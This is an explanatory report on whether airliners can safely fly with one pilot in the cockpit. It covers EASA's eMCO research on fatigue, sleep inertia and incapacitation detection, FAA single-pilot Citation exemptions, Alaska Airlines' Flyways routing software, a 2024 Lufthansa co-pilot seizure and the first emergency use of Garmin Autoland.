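The pilots who stayed awake may be as much of a concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed that they had briefly nodded off. They were also bored. The set-up made this worse by depriving them of coffee and food, and some kept still or avoided calling the cabin for fear of waking their colleague. Without a normal crew for comparison, Fischer and colleagues could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a short night and a long morning. (Their conclusion also lists workload as higher during the rest period, but their ratings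 and summary have it lower.)

*Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Marsman, Karwal and Simons, 2024) reviewed what was known about alertness during extended single-pilot cruise. Rutten and colleagues conclude from that review that evidence is lacking on how being alone for so long affects pilots. One captain in Braunschweig thought that after hours alone, the pilot flying might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the colleague who had just woken up.

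### Waking up properly can take half an hour

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The project's literature review, EASA's *Duration of Sleep Inertia*, estimates that it can last up to 35 minutes. Dorothee Fischer of DLR told the 2024 workshop that all the reviewed experiments took place in laboratories with healthy adults, none of them pilots. She added that the effect can last more than 70 minutes after several nights of less than six hours' sleep. Airline pilots on demanding rosters may well have such nights, so 35 minutes is not a safe upper limit for everyone.

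Rutten and colleagues assume that the impairment fades exponentially. As an invented example, suppose that it halves every seven minutes. After t minutes the remaining share is

remaining impairment = (1/2)^(t/7)

About 23% of the sleep inertia is left after the 15 minutes used in the A350 experiment, 14% after the 20 minutes in the current guidance on naps, and 3% after 35 minutes. Whether 23% matters depends on the task. A pilot at that level could probably read out a checklist, but choosing between three airports with bad weather is more demanding. The same waiting time applies to both tasks, which may be why the A350 captains ignored it.

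Leaving the decision to the pilot is a poor alternative because people with sleep inertia tend to overestimate how well they can perform. Rutten and colleagues instead ask for guidelines on which information and decisions a newly woken pilot can safely handle. Such guidelines would suit the way crews behave, but researchers would first have to measure how sleep inertia affects each task. Shorter naps would help by keeping pilots out of deep sleep, but they would also provide less of the rest that eMCO is supposed to allow.

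A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for any of this. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically remains capable of useful action for 15 to 30 seconds. To be safe, the resting pilot has to satisfy

time to wake + time to understand + time to put on the mask < 15 seconds

Rutten and colleagues consider it unclear whether a sleeping pilot can do this. Today, a relief pilot asleep in a bunk has the same problem, but two other pilots are at the controls. In eMCO, the pilot flying would have to manage the emergency alone, with help from an automatic descent system if the aircraft has one.

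The wait also makes toilet breaks difficult. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, but the pilot flying cannot leave the seat during a rest period, which can last up to two and a half hours. If the need becomes urgent, the crew can end up with one pilot absent and the other half awake. Participants in Braunschweig thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue, and most wanted shorter rest periods.

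### Noticing that a pilot is no longer fit to fly

A pilot who falls ill in eMCO has nobody in the next seat to notice. The benchmark for detection is a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, in which the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues want any replacement for the second pilot's monitoring to detect incapacitation about as quickly.

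A specification should limit the share of missed cases and the number of false alarms as well as the average detection time. If a sensor detects nine cases in ten after 40 seconds and misses the tenth, its average for those nine is better than a colleague's, but nobody wakes the resting pilot in the tenth case. Frequent false alarms would wake the resting pilot unnecessarily and defeat the purpose of the rest.

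Eye trackers can measure how often and how long a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Sensors can also measure heart or brain activity, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them or having so much personal data collected. Software could check for illogical inputs, but in cruise a pilot may make no inputs for a long time. According to Rutten and colleagues, no single instrument could measure every aspect of incapacitation. A second pilot can combine many clues, such as sweating, pale skin or an odd remark, and ask questions to find out more.

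Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot passed out at a random moment, the next visit would come 7.5 minutes later on average, five times the colleague's 90 seconds. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew at all. The aircraft could also prompt the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do. To bring the average delay down to 90 seconds, the prompts would have to come about every three minutes, or 50 times in a two-and-a-half-hour rest period. A confused pilot might still press the button out of habit.

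The project also surveyed European pilots about incapacitation and fatigue, and published the results in EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management*. Of the 6,300 respondents, 4,161 gave information about incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, that would mean one or two cases a year.

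This rate may be too high or too low. Rutten and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so the answers probably include partial incapacitation and exhaustion. Pilots with a case to report may also have been more likely to respond, but they could report only the cases they had noticed. Pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other type, and many had fallen asleep themselves or seen a colleague do so. A monitoring system for eMCO would therefore deal with drowsiness far more often than with heart attacks.

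### What the June 2025 conclusion means

Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons are the detection of incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking and sleep inertia. EASA reaches the same conclusion, with the current cockpit design as the reference and within the limits of the research.

Anyone who wants to change a safe system has to supply evidence that the change is safe, and the evidence for eMCO fell short. This conclusion does not show that eMCO is unsafe. A stronger negative finding would need a comparison in which lone pilots performed measurably worse than normal crews in the same emergencies, and neither European experiment included a normal crew. The earlier NASA and FAA experiment did, and it gives more reason for concern, although its captains rested and returned without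 any equipment designed for eMCO.

Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support handovers, but gave no details of how these would work, so the team could not judge the systems' effectiveness. The experiments used ordinary simulators, with paper checklists for the new procedures. No crew flew with a mature autonomous teammate that monitored the pilot, checked decisions and briefed the returning colleague.

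Regulators can therefore rely on the conclusion today, but it is a weak prediction about future aircraft. A better cockpit could plausibly have detected the mistaken choice of Lisbon and summarised the hydraulic failures for the captain, but it would help less with a pilot who needs half an hour to wake up.

### One pilot from take-off to landing

The team also did a preliminary study of single-pilot operations. One person may already fly some light business jets, such as the HondaJet and the Cessna Citation 525, if equipment such as an autopilot is working. Rutten and colleagues reject simply extending these rules to airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, in which an accident kills fewer people.

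Another option is to have a trained backup on board, perhaps a flight attendant or a pilot travelling as a passenger. This person would rarely pilot the aircraft and have trouble staying proficient, and a cargo airline would have to carry someone just for this role. The remaining options replace the second pilot with automation or with an operator on the ground who helps when needed.

Under both options, the aircraft must stay safe if the pilot collapses. In cruise, an autopilot can keep it stable for the minute or two it takes to notice the collapse. Close to the ground there may not be that much time, so the collapse has to be detected almost instantly, and the aircraft must then be able to abandon a take-off, or choose an airport and land, by itself. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a safe single-pilot airliner has to be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would then mainly be there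 to make decisions in situations that nobody had foreseen.

This job is awkward for a human because the pilot would spend most of the flight monitoring automation that rarely needs intervention, then have to make a difficult decision at short notice. Little research exists on how boredom followed by a sudden rise in workload affects such decisions. Moving the second pilot to the ground does not remove the problem, because the same doubt applies to a ground operator who follows several flights and steps in only when something goes wrong. The operator's link to the aircraft must also withstand faults and deliberate interference.

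Some of the necessary automation exists. Certain small aircraft can descend automatically after losing cabin pressure, or land themselves when a passenger presses a button. But Rutten and colleagues found no detailed descriptions or research from companies with practical experience of such systems, so their existence does not establish that an airline could rely on them.

### The positions of manufacturers, pilots and the regulator

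Before the results appeared, EASA said the main European manufacturers were confident that eMCO could be safe enough. They were working on separate safety cases. In a 2022 presentation summarised by Rutten and colleagues, Airbus listed what such an aircraft would have to do, including managing a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The list covers most of the weaknesses the researchers later found, so the manufacturers evidently understand the problem, but it doesn't show that they have solved it.

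The pilots in the survey worried about loneliness, boredom and fatigue, and about a workload near the ground that one person could not sustain. The pilots in Braunschweig objected that, in the longer term, novices would have fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues. The US pilots' union ALPA had already published a white paper, *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*, in 2019. If regulators treat eMCO and single-pilot flying separately, as the European pilots' association ECA wants, evidence for one will not automatically count as evidence for the other.

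At the 2024 workshop, Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, asked how the team could assess the risk of incapacitation without simulating it. Jan-Philipp Buch of DLR answered that the team could use simulated events only as examples, because about ten runs per task would not give statistically relevant results. Lozano also asked for a worst case in which the first officer had only the minimum experience. Neither experiment tested that case. In the A350 experiment, the least experienced pilot left alone had 3,200 flight hours, and in the A320 experiment only captains flew alone.

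Tanja Harter of ECA asked about fatigue that builds up over days, months or years of such flights, which the project could not assess with single test sessions. Ney Ricardo Moscati of the manufacturer Embraer asked whether pilots could sleep on command and whether results from Airbus cockpits would apply to other aircraft. The sleep recordings were encouraging about sleeping on command, since they showed that the first officers fell asleep within 10 to 20 minutes, but these pilots had been awake since the middle of the night.

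The sensitivity of the subject affected how the project communicated. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes growing attention from professional associations and unions. EASA asked the team to stop promoting its own website and decided against presentations at public events. Only EASA and the consultation group could attend the final event in June 2025, and 28 people took part instead of the planned 50 or more. EASA published the detailed reports, so outsiders can check the evidence, but independent researchers had less opportunity to challenge it during the project.

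EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards improving two-pilot cockpits, as reflected in its 2025 safety plan. The agency wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and resists security threats. Manufacturers would have to prove its benefits in normal two-pilot flights before EASA would consider new ways of crewing the aircraft. This gives them a reason to build the equipment that the researchers could not assess, and passengers still have the protection of a second pilot while the equipment is being tested.

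Testing a monitoring system on two-pilot flights could help answer some of the open questions. At the survey's rate, colleagues would notice about 200 cases of subtle incapacitation in 100,000 flight hours. If the system also detected all 200, its true miss rate for such cases would probably be below 1.5%. The trial would provide much less information about cases that both the colleague and the system missed, or about how a pilot flying alone would respond to an alarm that nobody else could confirm.

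## What records of real flights show

Pilots flew some older business jets alone without advanced cockpit automation. In 1984 the FAA began to exempt certain Cessna Citations from the requirement for a second pilot, and in September 2026 it decided to stop, partly because of their accident record. Airline dispatchers have worked with route-planning software for several years. In two recent emergencies, automation flew the aircraft while the pilots could not take over or chose not to. Records of real flights include events that no experimenter would have planned, but they are easy to misread because nobody controlled the conditions.

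### Citations flown by one pilot

The FAA certified some Citation models as small aircraft, which one pilot may fly with the right equipment on board. It certified others, including the Citation II and Citation V, under the rules for transport aircraft, and these need two pilots. The exemptions allowed a pilot to fly the second group alone after special training and a check.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that, over 18 years, jets certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as related jets certified for one pilot.

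| Accidents per aircraft, relative to the lower rate | Flown by one pilot | Flown by two pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Certified for two pilots | about 2 | not given |
| Certified for one pilot | 1 | not given |

The FAA compared the two cells in the left column, where the number of pilots is the same but the aircraft, their equipment and the pilots' training differ. The result suggests that flying alone is less safe in a jet certified for two pilots than in a jet certified for one. It doesn't show how much safer either jet would be with a second pilot. Measuring what a second pilot contributes would require comparing the two cells in the top row.

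The rate per aircraft also depends on how much each aircraft flies:

accidents per aircraft = accidents per flight hour × flight hours per aircraft

If two groups each have one accident per 100,000 hours, but one flies 400 hours a year and the other 200, the busier group will have twice the rate per aircraft despite being equally safe. A rate per aircraft can also understate a difference in safety. If the older jets fly less, which is plausible, their rate per hour is more than double that of the other group. If the FAA divided by the whole fleet of two-pilot Citations, including those that always carried two pilots, it understated the rate for those flown by one pilot.

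The notice gives no accident counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. If one group had 20 accidents and an equally large group had 10, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.3.

Training is the most obvious rival explanation. The exemptions belonged to training providers, which endorsed a pilot's logbook and had no further role in the pilot's flying. The FAA began examining the providers in 2024 and found incomplete records, training in unapproved devices and falsified checks. It withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 providers in one category. In May 2025, a Citation flown by one pilot crashed, killing six people on board. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. Investigators have not established the cause, but the case shows that poor preparation and the lack of a second pilot can occur on the same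 flight.

We can learn little from this history about an autonomous teammate, because the exemptions removed a pilot from a cockpit designed for two and relied on training to make up the difference. An airline that flew with a reduced crew would also remain responsible for its pilots, which the FAA contrasts with the Citation arrangement. The history is still a warning about evidence. In 1984 the agency told worried commenters that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and it expected the exemptions to supply data, but 42 years later it still cannot publish a rate per flight hour.

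*Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that industry groups dispute the data and have asked for a pause. At their October convention, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was open to another route, combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, the approval for modifying an existing aircraft design. He would require "at least an equivalent level of safety". *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) also describes the certificate as the main option under discussion. The FAA has announced neither a policy change nor a timetable. This route would at least sensibly require the applicant to show how the modified cockpit helps a lone pilot.

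### Routes that dispatchers can refuse

Flyways is probably the closest thing to NASA's diversion planner in daily airline use. Alaska Airlines first tried it in 2020 and adopted it the following year. It predicts weather and traffic across the United States and looks for better routes for flights that are planned or already in the air. According to the airline's press release, carried by World Airline News as *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021), the dispatcher decides whether to accept each route.

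Dispatchers refuse most of the software's proposals. According to Popular Science's *This change shaved 5.3 minutes off flight times*, the software found an improvement for 64% of flights during the six-month trial, and dispatchers used the new route around 30% of the time. The acceptance rate stayed about the same after the airline adopted the system. The accepted routes were 5.3 minutes faster on average, and the airline estimated that the trial saved nearly half a million gallons of fuel.

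The 30% could be a share of the proposals, in which case dispatchers changed about 19% of flights (0.64 × 0.30), or a share of all flights, in which case they accepted nearly half of the proposals (0.30 / 0.64). *Flight Paths Optimized* supports the first reading, since it reports that dispatchers accepted a third of the recommendations. But it also reports the 5.3-minute saving on 63% of flights, which would be hard to achieve if dispatchers rejected so many recommendations. The 63% is probably the share of flights for which the software proposed a change. If so, the average saving across all flights is about one minute.

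These are the airline's own figures, and they cover fuel and time. Alaska Airlines also presents the system as a way to find efficient routes and cut emissions. The savings don't show whether dispatchers understand less about each flight when they use the system, or whether they reject otherwise good routes because of information the software lacks.

The refusals are somewhat more informative because they show that dispatchers were not approving everything the software proposed. The steady rate suggests that they did not start doing so in the first months. In NASA's experiment with three amounts of explanation, pilots usually took the planner's runway, but the stakes were different. A dispatcher who ignores a shorter route loses a few minutes and keeps a plan that already works, while a pilot with a sick passenger has to land somewhere. A dispatcher short of time can also refuse or accept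 a proposal without looking at it.

We would learn more from the reasons dispatchers give for refusing suggestions. According to a profile titled *Alaska Airlines*, Flyways asks dispatchers why they dismissed a suggestion and learns from the answer. This lets dispatchers pass on knowledge, though it may not let them enter a new fact during an event, a capability NASA's prototype lacked. It also makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because if the software learns to propose what dispatchers like, acceptance will rise even if they check every route as carefully as before.

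An airline could get closer to measuring dispatchers' awareness with records it probably already has. It could count how often dispatchers opened the weather before accepting a route, and how often they later had to change the route because of something that was already visible when they accepted it. It could also have dispatchers work through replays of old flights in which the proposed route includes a closed airport, an error it would not plant in a real flight.

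OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that Alaska's dispatchers still use the software to compare options before picking a route. The FAA has chosen the same company for an overhaul of US airspace, so the software may take on a larger role. If a dispatcher's proposal and the traffic forecast used to judge it came from the same models, an error in those models could pass both checks.

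### Ten minutes alone with a seizure

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was cruising over Spain with 205 people on board when its captain went to the lavatory. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. The official account is *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) by Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, which had the voice and data recordings.

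| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The captain leaves and the cockpit door closes |
| 10:32:06 | The co-pilot's seizure begins |
| 10:32:15–10:32:49 | He switches off a flight-control computer, presses a rudder pedal hard, and changes radar and audio settings, all unintentionally |
| 10:34:51 | A controller begins three calls to the flight and gets no answer |
| 10:35:31 | Another Lufthansa crew calls the next sector, and the controller mistakes it for the silent flight |
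| 10:39:27 | The captain makes the first of five attempts with the normal door code |
| 10:40:47 | The cabin crew call the cockpit and get no answer |
| 10:41:52 | The captain enters the emergency code |
| 10:42:04 | The co-pilot opens the door by hand and the captain gets in |

For more than seven minutes, nobody who could help knew that anything was wrong. The captain had talked with the co-pilot about the weather just before leaving and noticed nothing unusual, and the cabin crew had no reason to look. The controller had the best clue, three unanswered calls, but thought they were explained by a similar call sign that came up on the next frequency.

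The captain was still in command but was locked out of the cockpit. The emergency code opens the door after a delay unless someone inside sets a switch to "LOCK". That switch is on the same pedestal as the radar and audio controls that the co-pilot moved during the seizure. If the co-pilot had also knocked the switch to "LOCK", the captain would have been locked out for longer. The captain spent two minutes and 25 seconds trying the normal methods, assuming that the code had been mistyped or the co-pilot was busy, and got in 12 seconds after entering the emergency code.

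The autopilot corrected a 5-degree roll and a 2-degree change of heading and kept the aircraft on its planned route. It came close to disconnecting, because the co-pilot pushed the pedal with a force of 488 newtons, and moving the pedal far enough to disconnect the autopilot takes 450 to 500 newtons. In a European database, the investigators found three other flights on which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and unintentionally moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected on two of them. On all three, the other pilot was in the cockpit and took over immediately.

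A fit pilot took almost ten minutes to reach the controls, over six times the 90-second average for noticing subtle incapacitation in the 1971 simulator study. Software could have raised the alarm sooner. The pedal set off a master warning within 15 seconds of the seizure's onset, nobody responded, and NASA's ground station had an alert for unanswered warnings. But a cruder monitor that counted any input as a sign of a working pilot would have missed the seizure, because the co-pilot moved several controls in under a minute.

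The investigators concluded that a second authorised person in the cockpit, usually a flight attendant, could have spotted the problem and let the captain in. Lufthansa had once required this but dropped the rule after deciding it did not increase safety. The commission recommended that EASA tell airlines about the case so that they could reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone, but it did not ask for a new mandate.

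A first seizure in the air is rare. The commission cites an estimate for 10,000 pilots, each with a yearly risk of 0.05% and in the air for about a twentieth of the year:

10,000 × 0.0005 × 1/20 = 0.25 seizures in flight per year

That is one every four years. If pilots are alone for 2% of their flying time, a figure chosen for illustration, one will have a seizure while alone once in 200 years. If eMCO raised the share to 25%, it would happen once in 16 years among the same 10,000 pilots. If the bunk is in the cockpit, the sleeping colleague would be closer than the captain was, but would have to wake up first. Nothing on the Lufthansa flight would reliably have woken anyone outside the cockpit.

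### Conscious pilots and an automatic landing

Garmin's Autoland is designed to land a plane when no pilot is able to. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. It picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Its inspiration was the 1999 crash of a Learjet that had lost cabin pressure and flown on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew.

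Garmin Emergency Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The pilots were conscious but decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

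The FAA confirmed the activation and the safe landing in a statement to CBS News (*Plane makes safe emergency landing in Colorado without a pilot's help*) and opened an investigation. The agency said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, but it did not mention incapacitation. The rest of the crew's story comes from their employer. That account is consistent with the video described by AOPA, in which two people who had left the aircraft unaided talk to a first responder, and with fire officials' report that nobody needed treatment.

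People on the ground understood the situation differently. A synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the emergency and tower frequencies. A nearby pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure, but the tower controller described the King Air as having no radio. The controller cleared it to land on any runway, and other flights stayed out of the airspace for about an hour. That response was right whether or not the crew was conscious. In a more complicated emergency, the mistake could have mattered, because a controller who believes that nobody is awake will not pass on a warning that only a pilot could use.

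The software had presented an assumption as a fact. It had data showing that the cabin had lost pressure and that the system was engaged, but none on the pilots' condition. The message "Emergency autoland engaged, crew condition unknown" would have been accurate and nearly as short.

The pilots kept their legal authority and, unlike the captain in NASA's lockout pattern, could take back control of the aircraft, but only all of it at once. The Air Current reports that one pilot was recorded saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and that another voice on the radio added that they could not switch frequencies without cancelling Autoland. A crew that wanted help with the flying therefore had to give up normal radio contact, which it could still handle well.

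It is also unclear whether the pilots knew enough to supervise the landing. According to The Air Current, the flight manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon an approach and climb away. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, the pilots would have had to disconnect the system and fly the climb themselves, after perhaps 20 minutes of watching. Pilots who expected Autoland to do this could easily wait too long to take over.

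Garmin had certified the system on the assumption that the alternative was a crash. That justified a lower standard of reliability than for an airliner's automatic landing equipment, and made the system affordable for small aircraft. The assumption doesn't hold when the pilots are fit to fly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system lands safely 99 times in 100. That is far better than a passenger who cannot fly would do, but worse than a crew that would succeed 999 times in 1,000. The King Air's pilots may still have chosen well, since cloud, ice and wearing oxygen masks made their own chances worse than usual. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, including about what a conscious pilot would want from the system.

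*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and the Colorado landing was still the only recorded emergency activation. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate above about 2.5%, so the landing adds little to confidence in the system, which has to rest on Garmin's test flights and analysis. But the first crew to use the system did so in a way its designers had hardly considered, so the landing does provide some evidence about how people use it.

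### What goes unrecorded

Real flights include details that experimenters would be unlikely to think of. An experimenter could stage a seizure in a simulator, but probably wouldn't have another aircraft from the same airline call just when it would mislead the controller. A simulator study of Autoland probably wouldn't have included two healthy pilots who let it land. Experiments on single-pilot flying start with properly trained participants, so they cannot show what happens when a training provider falsifies the checks.

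Records of real flights cover pilot incapacitation very unevenly. The FAA counted 39 incapacitations among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, or 0.045 per 100,000 flight hours. Yet in two anonymous surveys of more than 3,000 airline pilots, also cited by the Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, about 30% said they had been incapacitated in flight at some time, mostly by stomach trouble. The rate of subtle incapacitation that pilots reported in the recent European survey was more than 4,000 times the FAA's rate. Much of that gap comes from definitions, since the FAA counted only pilots who could perform no duties. Some of it must come from events that nobody reported because the other pilot dealt with them.

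Two of the 47 flights in the FAA study ended in an accident, or about 4%. The 47 don't include minor episodes, so the true accident rate for all incapacitations on two-pilot flights is probably lower. The rate could be much higher for a pilot flying alone, because these flights had another pilot to take over.

Successful interventions by people are the hardest to count. When a pilot monitoring notices the wrong altitude on the autopilot panel and says so, the colleague corrects it and the flight continues. If second pilots catch 99 of every 100 such errors, investigators will see only the one they missed, and accident records will greatly understate the second pilots' contribution. Automation, by contrast, can get too much credit when its interventions are dramatic. The Colorado landing was news around the country, although the crew might well have landed safely without the automation. Cirrus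 credits its aircraft parachute with saving 270 lives, but pilots could conceivably have landed some of those aircraft by hand.

Flight data recorders supply only some of the missing information. They can show that someone selected 12,000 feet and changed it to 11,000 four seconds later, but not which pilot noticed the mistake or whether a pilot flying alone would have noticed it.
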